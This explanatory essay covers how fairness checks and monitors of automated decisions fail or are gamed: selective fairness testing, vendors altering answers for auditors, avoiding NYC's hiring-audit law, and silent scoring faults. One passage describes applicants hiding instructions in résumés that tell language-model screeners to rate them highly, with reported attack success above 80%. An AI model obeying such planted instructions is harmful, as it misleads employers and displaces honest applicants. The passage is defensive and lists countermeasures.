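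Every number in the vendor's report is correct. The mistake is treating the highest of 20 noisy measurements as if it were the only one. If the vendor had tested all the models on the same people, the models' measurement errors would have been more alike and the exaggeration smaller. Larger tests would also reduce the exaggeration. With 3,000 men and 3,000 women per test, the best measured ratio would be about 0.79, just below the limit.

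Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real records. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men's and women's selection rates, using each of ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table shows the results for mortgage records from Boston. The last column shows the split on which logistic regression, a standard statistical model, did best.

| Model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on one chosen division |
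|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

On average, logistic regression was the least fair of the four by a factor of about two, but a developer could present it as the fairest by reporting only the chosen division. On German credit records, its gap averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 points on its best division.

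A developer can get the same result by testing on an unrepresentative population. When Black and colleagues trained and tested models on the urban part of the Boston data and then applied them to a more rural area, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. In a similar test with income data, the model with the smallest gap in California did not have the smallest gap in Tennessee. These small demonstrations on lending and income records show that D-hacking is easy, but they don't show that hiring vendors do it.

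Developers already use most of these countermeasures when they measure accuracy. Black and colleagues recommend testing fairness on several divisions of the data, reporting confidence intervals, registering the test plan in advance and recording every analysis, including discarded ones. A regulator could also test models on a population that developers have never seen. It would have to replace that population regularly, because developers who submit enough models can fit them even to a hidden test. The researchers note that US courts have long required people who allege discrimination to show that a disparity isn't due to chance. They argue that a company claiming its model is fair should have to meet a comparable standard.

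### Repairing a model after a breach

An employer should still act when a model breaches a limit, because the limit is meant to get a bad model changed. A vendor that compares 20 models to find a fairer one may be doing what it should.

In the example, the search achieved nothing because all 20 models were equally unfair. Suppose their true ratios also vary, typically by 0.07 around 0.75. The model with the highest measured ratio would then measure at about 0.93 and have a true ratio of about 0.84. The employer would get a model that is fairer than average, but less fair than its test result implies.

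The vendor can tell whether an improvement is real by testing the chosen model once more, on applicants whose data was not used to choose it. If the improvement disappears, it was due to chance in the original sample. The vendor must also report how many models it tried and how many times it retested them, because repeating the final test until a model passes is also D-hacking.

It also helps to ask whether a change affects who advances or only the calculation. Removing a question unrelated to the work changes who advances, while moving a job into a different reporting category changes only the calculation.

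Some changes improve the ratio without helping anyone. If Ruth's employer discouraged 90 of the 180 women it would have rejected from applying, 120 of the remaining 210 would advance. Women's selection rate would rise from 40% to 57%, above the men's 55%, and the employer would satisfy its limit, but no more women would get interviews.

### Systems that behave differently under audit

An outside auditor usually tests a system by sending it invented cases. If the provider recognises these cases, it can give them better answers than ordinary applicants would get. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests.

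A provider of hiring software may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends profiles of 100 men and 100 women, and the model would advance 55 of the men and 40 of the women. The provider has to advance only four more women for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's to reach 0.80. After the audit, it goes back to the original model.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyses this kind of manipulation. It assumes that the provider gets all the auditor's cases at once and can tell that they are from an audit. The provider computes its model's real answers, alters them until they look fair and sends back the altered versions. As a defence, the paper proposes that the auditor use prior knowledge of which answers are likely, such as a private collection of cases with known outcomes. If the provider's answers are too far from what a real model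 would produce, the auditor has reason to suspect manipulation.

The defence works better against large changes than small ones. If an honest model disagrees with the auditor's labels on 15% of cases, the auditor expects about 30 disagreements in 200, give or take 5, so four altered answers would not stand out. If the model had advanced only 22 women, the provider would have to alter 22 answers, and the auditor would probably notice if it had labelled most of the women in those altered cases unsuitable.

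An auditor can also hide which cases count. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The provider answers a large set of cases, and the auditor retrieves the answers to the ones it wants. If the 200 profiles are hidden among 10,000, half of them women, the provider would have to advance about 200 more women across the whole set to change the four answers it needs.

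Despite the paper's title, the method does not prevent all manipulation, as its authors acknowledge. The provider knows the larger set and could treat everyone in it favourably, in which case passing the audit would reveal little about other applicants. The authors suggest combining the method with checks outside the protocol. For instance, the auditor could submit a random 100 of the 10,000 profiles as ordinary job applications. If the provider had altered 200 answers, the auditor would have an 87% chance of catching at least one.

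Other defences rely on independent data or on cryptographic proofs that the provider calculated its fairness figures correctly. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), all these approaches assume that the auditor is honest. The paper points out that if the auditor colludes with the provider, the auditor's data may not be the model's real answers, and a proof of correct calculation wouldn't reveal this.

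Suppose five auditors each measure the gap between men's and women's selection rates. Four find 15 percentage points in favour of men. The fifth, colluding with the provider, falsely reports 25 points in favour of women. The average is 7 points in favour of men, within a limit of 10. The median is still 15, because the other four agree. But if each auditor has data on different jobs or regions, an honest auditor with an unusual result looks much like a dishonest one, and defences that discount outliers become less reliable. Collusion is a realistic concern where employers choose and pay their own auditors, as they do in New York City.

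How often hiring vendors manipulate audits, if they do so at all, is unknown. An employer is better placed than an outsider to check its vendor because it can calculate the impact ratio from decisions on its real applicants. The vendor couldn't change that ratio by giving an auditor special answers, but it could still raise it without helping anyone, by advancing fewer people from the favoured group.

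### Employers that place themselves out of scope

An employer can avoid an audit if the law lets it decide whether its software is covered. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly published audit, is the best-studied example of such a law. In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers the way a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

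Although 5% of the employers posted an audit, outsiders can't infer how many of the rest broke the law. An employer may have no visible audit because it doesn't use such software, has never heard of the law, has decided that its software isn't covered, or hid the report so well that the students missed it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When the team contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

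The definition makes that answer easy to give. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one adviser put their audits aside after the city adopted this definition in April 2023, on the grounds that humans were sufficiently involved. But a recruiter's involvement is weak evidence of independent judgement. In the American experiment described earlier, participants followed even severely biased recommendations most of the time.

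Employers that publish their audits seem to have good results, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.8. But some auditors in a companion study believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, breach the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. One employer had removed its report before the students started looking, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

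This suggests that employers withhold bad results, but the nine low ratios don't prove it. Audits are allowed to pool data from several employers, and pooling hid almost all the breaches at pymetrics. Reports are also allowed to leave out very small groups, and they omitted 20% of the ratios for that reason. An employer that followed every rule and withheld nothing could therefore easily publish only ratios above 0.8.

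Employers still have a strong incentive to withhold a bad result. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation, but only if it discovers the violation. Any lawyer looking for a discrimination case can see a published ratio of 0.60. The law doesn't protect employers who publish from lawsuits, so an employer's own lawyer, if cautious, might consider it less risky to withhold the result.

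At least one employer responded by not using its software for jobs in New York City. This is also avoidance, but it is legal and open, and New York applicants are no longer subject to an unaudited tool.

Employers would find it harder to claim that the law doesn't apply to them if it covered any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight recruiters say they give it. The city could also require each employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such software. Filing neither would then be a clear violation. There is currently no central register, so even the city would have to search employers' websites for audits.

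### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

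Timko and Schmidt, consultants whose firm sells such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These companies had at least tried to comply, and the 17 findings don't cover employers that published nothing.

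The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers and received very few (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Rejected applicants who don't know that software ranked them won't know to complain about it. Those who did complain might not get through, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's information line never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

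The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. An employer that publishes nothing would therefore still face little risk of enforcement.

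The department has since become better equipped. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The department has also warned companies about algorithms that harm workers. Its largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from DoorDash, was about delivery workers' pay, not hiring software.

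### Regents exam scores just above the pass mark

The people who operate a cut-off can also move individuals across it. New York State's Regents exams, which students must pass to graduate from high school, had important cut-offs at 55 and 65 points. Until the early 2010s, teachers marked the exams at their own schools and re-marked some that scored just below a cut-off. The state required this re-marking in certain subjects to make sure borderline students hadn't failed by mistake.

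Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) examined exam results from New York City in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. When many thousands of students take an exam, the number at each score should rise and fall smoothly. Instead, too few students scored just below the cut-offs and too many scored at or just above them. The researchers estimated how many students should have been near each cut-off by fitting a smooth curve to the scores further away.

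Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 students at each score from 63 to 66, and the actual numbers are 600, 600, 1,600 and 1,200. Then there are 800 fewer students than predicted at 63 and 64, and 800 more at 65 and 66. The simplest explanation is that teachers raised 800 (40%) of the 2,000 scores that should have been 63 or 64. The researchers found about the same share for real scores just below the cut-offs between 2004 and 2010. The method estimates how many scores teachers raised, but it can't identify the students.

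Dee and colleagues found little sign that pressure from school ratings or performance pay led teachers to raise scores, and they think teachers mostly wanted to help their students. It is less clear whether the higher scores did help. A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but reduced the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points. Some students probably missed a second attempt that would have taught them the material.

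Two changes ended the practice. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had fallen just short, and most of the excess disappeared. The rest disappeared when New York City moved the marking to central sites where teachers didn't mark their own school's exams. The scores became smooth once the marking changed, which is also the best evidence that the excess came from the teachers and not from the design of the exam.

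The automatic rescoring in Texas likewise gives a second chance only to students who fell just short. The Texas scorers have less reason to be generous because they aren't the students' own teachers, but the state could check its results for the same pattern. Employers can do the same check if recruiters are allowed to adjust scores by hand. If unusually many applicants score exactly 0.50, somebody is probably moving people across the cut-off.

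### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants hide text in their résumés that a recruiter can't see but the software reads. It may contain extra keywords or an instruction to a language model to rate the applicant highly. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scanned with AI, or some 100,000 a year. Greenhouse, which makes recruiting software, put the share at about 1% for the first half of that year. The companies have different applicants and may not count the same things, so another employer's rate could be outside that range.

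Even 1% matters when places are scarce. If 2,400 people apply for 200 interviews and 1% use the trick, that is 24 applicants. If it works for all of them, they take 12% of the interviews, nearly all from people who would otherwise have qualified. At 10%, 240 applicants would use it, enough to fill every place.

The trick doesn't always work, because many systems ignore the instructions or flag them. But *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), which tested language models as résumé screeners, found that some types of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The defences tested reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and they made the models reject more genuine applicants.

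The most reliable countermeasure to hidden text in résumés is to have the software read only what a person would see on the page. An employer can also compare the visible text with all the text in the file and send any résumé with a large difference to a recruiter. It shouldn't reject these résumés automatically, since a template or a conversion error can leave invisible text in an honest applicant's file.

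### Writing for the scorer

Most adaptation is not deceptive. Applicants have always used words from the job advertisement, and many now ask a language model to improve their résumés. Using a model can affect results even if every statement in the résumé is true. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

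An applicant who benefits from this has not lied, but the employer's score now partly measures which model she used. Good writing also becomes less informative when everyone has access to it. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com and estimated that when tailored applications no longer distinguish good workers, employers hire the most able fifth 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from an economic model of the market, not a direct comparison, but they are a reason for an employer to recheck a cut-off it chose before applicants had these tools.

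In exams, students can write for the scoring engine instead of a reader. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Stumping E-Rater*, a study for ETS, the testing organisation that developed the engine. They invited writing experts to produce essays that the engine would score too high or too low. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high, and one essay that repeated the same paragraphs over and over got the top mark. Engines have changed a great deal since then, and the Texas software now gives repeated text an automatic zero, but such rules catch only the tricks their designers know about.

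A student who learns to state her argument clearly because the engine gives higher scores for it has also adapted to the scorer, but her essay has improved. The agency can use its random check sample to distinguish this from gaming. If human and engine scores both rise over the years, students are probably writing better. If only the engine's scores rise, students have learned what raises the engine's scores. The comparison works only if the human scorers apply the same standard every year.

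## How the safeguards fail without anyone noticing

A limit can also fail when nobody is trying to get around it. In a silent failure, a fault harms people while every monitor shows normal operation. A teacher found such a fault in Massachusetts, and journalists found one in the Netherlands. In Washington, D.C., a contractor found its own error, but only after the school system had fired someone because of it.

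### Mis-scored essays in Massachusetts

In 2025 the engine that scores essays for MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests, gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state's education department, DESE, attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue. A Lowell elementary school teacher had noticed that some scores didn't fit the essays and alerted the principal and the district in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays that were off by one and two points. A third had received 0 out of 7, and she thought it deserved a 6. In grades 3 and 4 the whole English test is worth 44 points, according to DESE's *Using MCAS Early Release Data* (2025), so a six-point error lowers a child's score by almost a seventh of the total.

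The contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays. DESE said the problem was over by early August, before families normally get their full reports in the autumn.

Human scorers reread 10% of the essays in grades 3–8 as a check, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. But DESE said it learned of the fault during the period when districts can report problems with preliminary results, and it did not say the rereading had found it.

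A limit on average agreement could not have revealed the fault, which affected 0.19% of the essays. A random tenth of the 750,000 essays is 75,000, of which about 140 would be affected. Even if the fault turned a match between engine and human into a mismatch on all 140, agreement would drop by only 0.19 percentage points. If the two normally agree on 70% of essays, chance alone typically moves the agreement rate by 0.17 points in a sample of this size.

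The table compares three measures, assuming that all 140 essays got a 0 and deserved a 6. It also assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that, on a normal day, a human gives at least 4 points to one essay in 10,000 that got a 0 from the engine.

| Measure in the check sample | Normal | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Mean difference, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.007 |
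| Essays with 0 from the engine and 4 or more from a human | about 8 | about 150 |

The mean difference is only a twentieth of the usual limit of 0.15, and the fault would have had to affect about 28,000 essays to reach that limit. But the number of unexpected zeros is almost 20 times its normal value. Two of the three Lowell essays were off by only a point or two, so perhaps only a third of the faulty essays would show up as unexpected zeros, but there would still be about 55 instead of the usual 8.

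Crocker-Roberge suggested that having humans check 10% of essays may not be enough yet. Doubling the share would let humans see more of the faulty essays, but it would hardly help a monitor that tracks average agreement, because faulty essays would still be only 0.19% of those checked (280 of 150,000).

A separate limit for each batch of essays would have caught the faulty ones if they were close together. Suppose all 1,400 were in one batch of 5,000. Humans would recheck 500 essays from that batch, including 140 faulty ones, and agreement would fall from 70% to about 50%, a drop nearly ten times the typical chance variation. If the faulty essays were spread evenly over 150 such batches, each batch would contain about nine, too few for a batch limit to detect. DESE had the score distributions of randomly selected batches re-examined only after the Lowell report.

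Limits by district would not have helped. The 1,400 faulty essays were spread across 145 districts, almost ten in each, so the 10% check would have included about one per district on average. DESE put the effect at an average of one or two students per affected district, which doesn't fit its other figures. Students write two essays from grade 5 upwards, but even if every affected student had two wrong scores, that would be about five students per district. Perhaps the department meant one or two per school.

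The state could also look for zeros that conflict with the rest of a student's test. A child who did well on everything else and wrote a full page is unlikely to deserve a 0, and having a person score such essays would cost little.

A teacher noticed the problem partly by luck. DESE released only about half of the essays in grades 3–8 to schools, so nobody in a school could have checked the others. In a June webinar, DESE told schools to look for missing results, wrong student numbers and wrong participation status, but its list did not include doubtful essay scores. It also asked them to wait for a reporting window before raising most discrepancies. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) sets that window at 6–11 August, about three weeks after Lowell raised the problem.

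Even a large fault can reach schools. In Mississippi, a contractor mis-scored most of the preliminary state test results for spring 2024, and districts received them before the correction came, according to Our Tupelo's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds* (2024). Some students ended up graduating in the summer. A limit on averages could plausibly have caught the fault if someone had checked the results against it before releasing them.

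### The Dutch checks on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays it, sent inspectors to students' homes to check whether they lived there. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to choose whom to visit. The profile gave higher scores to younger students, students on vocational courses and students who lived near their parents. Staff worked down the list from the highest score and selected students for a visit. The profile used fixed rules and no machine learning, according to *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Minister of Education, Culture and Science.

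By DUO's own measure, the checks worked well. Inspectors found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with less than 4% in random samples. These figures come from *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Algorithm Audit found no sign that DUO had ever tested whether the profile put some demographic groups in the high-risk categories more often than others. In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked for direct discrimination and found none, because the profile didn't use students' origin. DUO apparently didn't consider indirect effects.

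The children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents live closer to their parents on average, so an indirect effect was likely. Staff also counted distance a second time. In 2014, students registered 0 km from their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Algorithm Audit thinks this was probably because staff had instructions to look for students living near their parents.

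In June 2023 journalists published a survey of lawyers who had defended students accused of misusing the grant. The students had a migration background in 367 of 376 court cases (98%), according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). The sample was not representative, because only 32 of the 70 lawyers approached shared information and the survey covered only students who went to court. The minister still responded by immediately replacing the profile with random checks. By then DUO had visited about 26,800 students and found no misuse in roughly two thirds of cases (about 18,000).

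The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. Its evidence came from the consultancy PwC, which had no data on the students' own backgrounds, so it used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood. Statistics Netherlands later supplied the missing data. Algorithm Audit then found that students with a non-European background were heavily over-represented at every step, and DUO called the distortion "even stronger than thought", NL Times reported. These students got more visits even when their risk of fraud was low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

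DUO could have made PwC's neighbourhood comparison every year without holding sensitive data on individuals. To detect the skew, it would have had to compare who got a visit. PwC generally found no further skew in the decisions that followed the visits, so monitoring only those decisions would have shown equal treatment for eleven years.

### The Washington teacher ratings

Public schools in Washington, D.C., rated teachers with the IMPACT system, and the ratings could affect bonuses and jobs. For some teachers, 35% of the rating was a value-added score, calculated by the contractor Mathematica Policy Research. The score estimated how much a teacher had raised pupils' test results beyond what the pupils' earlier results and circumstances would predict. In December 2013 the school system disclosed that 44 teachers had received wrong ratings for the previous school year because of a programming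 error.

The error affected 44 of the school system's 4,000 teachers, which was about 1% of all teachers but 10% of those with value-added scores, according to official statements reported by Education Week (2013). The school system had fired one of the 44 because of the error and was trying to reinstate that teacher. Amsterdam News' *DC schools give false teacher evaluations* (2014) reported that it was the most significant error since the evaluation system began five years earlier.

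Jason Kamras, the school system's personnel chief, called the mistake "a small technical error" in a letter to the teachers' union. HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* printed the letter in full. A small error can still have a large effect near a cut-off. If the value-added score makes up 35% of the rating, an error of 10 points out of 100 changes the rating by 3.5 points. That would not affect most teachers, but one who should have scored 2 points above the dismissal cut-off could lose their job.

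Of the 44 ratings, 22 were too high and 22 too low, according to an email from Kamras in an Education Week (2013) opinion blog. If the errors were of similar size, they cancelled out in the average rating, so no limit on that average could have revealed them. If another analyst had written a separate program and run it on the same data, the two sets of scores would have differed for the affected teachers, revealing the errors.

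A programming error could have occurred in many places. *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2012-2013 School Year*, the official description of the method, includes steps to divide pupils' time between teachers, correct for measurement error in earlier tests, make different grades comparable and turn the results into evaluation scores. An error in any of these steps can produce scores that look plausible.

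The contractor itself eventually found the error. Kamras wrote that the school system had "made no mistakes" because the calculation was the contractor's. But the school system used the scores to fire people, so it needed its own way to check them.

### Why the monitors reported nothing wrong

DUO had no data on students' backgrounds, so it could not report any difference between groups. Partly missing data are common, as with applicants' race in the pymetrics records. In an automated monitor, missing data can look like a pass. If no applicant for a job has stated their sex, the impact ratio is undefined. In many programming languages, the test "is the ratio below 0.8?" returns "no" for an undefined number, so the dashboard shows green. The monitor should mark such a job as untested, like one with too few applicants, and raise an alarm if that lasts more than, say, three months. An organisation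 that can't hold sensitive data may be able to get a statistics office to help with the comparison, as DUO eventually did.

Other checks use samples too small to compare groups. DUO's random samples covered 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and about 14 and 11 of them had misused the grant. That was enough to show only that the selected students misused it more often than average. If a fifth of students belonged to a group that misused the grant twice as often as everyone else, the 2014 sample would contain about five cases from that group and nine from the rest, and a test would usually miss the difference. Algorithm Audit analysed both samples and found no adequate support for using age or type of education in the profile, though it noted that a larger sample might change the result for education.

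DUO would have had better data if it had always made 10% of its visits at random. It would then have had about 2,700 random visits and 100 cases of misuse to learn from. However, it would have missed about 800 of some 9,000 cases, because random visits find so much less misuse.

A monitor can also depend on the system it is supposed to check. DUO's success rate covered only students whom the profile and the staff had selected, so it could not show whether each criterion belonged in the profile. A monitor has a similar problem if it reads only the table where hiring software stores its scores. Suppose Ruth's employer receives 1,000 applications and the software can't open 80 of them. Those 80 people never get a score, so they are missing from every selection rate. The employer can detect the gap by comparing the number of applications received with the total scored, withdrawn or sent to a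 recruiter unscored, which should be equal. Human checks can also depend on the system if reviewers see its result first and follow it.

Some faults also prevent the complaints that would reveal them. Ruth can't complain about a gap between men and women that she can't see. A teacher whose rating is too high has no reason to complain, and Kamras wrote in his letter that the school system would not tell teachers whose corrected scores would be lower. In Texas, the fee for unsuccessful rescoring requests led the Dallas school district to submit fewer tests for review, Government Technology reported.

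Even people who can complain usually don't. Suppose teachers in Massachusetts checked the scores of one in 20 released essays and reported one in five of the errors they found. About 700 of the 1,400 faulty essays would have been released, so the state could expect seven reports. If the fault had affected only 140 essays, the state would have an even chance of receiving none.

Finally, an organisation may have the warning and not act on it. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that people already knew in 2010 that DUO's staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name" for visits. This did not prompt anyone to re-examine the profile. A few years later, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in the reports of its external inspectors. In the letter, the minister acknowledges that the ministry and DUO did not respond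 adequately to signals between 2010 and 2022, and that DUO's reports to the ministry were mainly about money.

Better statistics would not stop people from ignoring alarms. Each alarm needs a named owner, a deputy and a deadline. If neither person has recorded a decision within three working days, for instance, the system could pause automatically. An employer may find that drastic, but it keeps the system from running indefinitely after an alarm is ignored.

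### Planting faults and rehearsing a pause

An organisation can test a monitor by planting faults and seeing whether it raises an alarm. Tomás's testing agency could copy a day's scores, change 0.19% of them to 0 and feed the copy to the monitor, keeping it separate from the real results. A test like this in Massachusetts would have shown in advance that average agreement barely changes with such a fault. If the monitor detects 20 out of 20 planted faults, the agency can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 86% of faults of that kind. If it detects five out of five, the figure is only 55%.

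Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the agency hides 20 wrong scores among the essays that humans recheck, and the reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewers have found about three quarters of the real errors, and about ten remain. The true number may be higher, because people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. An employer could also plant a few wrong recommendations to see whether its recruiters reject them.

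The fallback needs a rehearsal too. In 2024, humans scored New Hampshire's writing tests for the first time in at least five years, according to Gibson. The state knew about the change before the tests, but a pause trigger may go off without warning. In a drill, Ruth's employer would stop the software for 100 applications and time how long decisions take to stop and how long recruiters need per application. If recruiters need 14 minutes instead of the assumed six, 2,400 applications would take 560 hours instead of 240, and the employer would learn this before it had to rely on them. The drill should also include the override and the restart, since the only person who can approve them may have left the company.

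### Alarms for missing data

A monitor that stops receiving data usually stops raising alarms, so it needs a separate alarm for silence. To set one, the employer has to know how long a gap is normal. If applications from women arrive independently at an average rate of r per day, the probability of receiving none in t days is

e^(−rt).

At four applications a day, the probability of two days without any is 0.03%, so the employer can set the alarm at two days and rarely get a false alarm. At one application every two days, the employer would have to wait 16 days for the same certainty. Applications may also slow down at weekends and holidays, and the employer would have to allow for that.

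The employer should check for missing data in individual fields as well as track the total number of applications. If the share of applicants without a recorded sex jumps from 10% to 60% after a change to the website, the impact ratio may still look normal, but it is now calculated from a minority of the applicants. The alarm for missing data should run on a different computer from the monitor, because otherwise one crash could disable both.

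### Appeals as an independent signal

Appeals can reveal a fault that the monitor misses, because they come from people who have seen a result and disagree with it. DUO, for example, lost one in four court cases over alleged misuse of the grant, according to Erasmus Magazine. Some of those losses may have been unrelated to the risk profile, since a court ruled in 2016 that DUO could not use unauthorised inspectors and students won cases on that ground. DUO still had good reason to find out why it lost so often.

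The number of appeals by itself is a poor measure of error. In Texas, requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, KSAT reported. Scoring is unlikely to have become 23 times worse in two years. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the increase to greater awareness among districts. A district may also file no appeals for reasons unrelated to accuracy. North East, a district in the San Antonio area, requested no rescoring after deciding that rescoring would not improve scores or school ratings, according to KSAT.

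A sudden difference in appeals between questions, schools or groups is more informative than the total number of appeals, because growing awareness of the appeals process would tend to raise appeals everywhere. Suppose 40% of appeals about one essay question succeed, compared with 15% for the others. To help determine whether the question has a general scoring problem, the agency should then have humans read a random sample of its unappealed answers, because people choose which scores to appeal.

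An appeal rate near zero may only mean that people don't know how to appeal, or that their appeals are never processed. An organisation can check whether appeals are processed by submitting a few test appeals and tracking them, similar to how New York State's auditors made test calls to New York City's information line.
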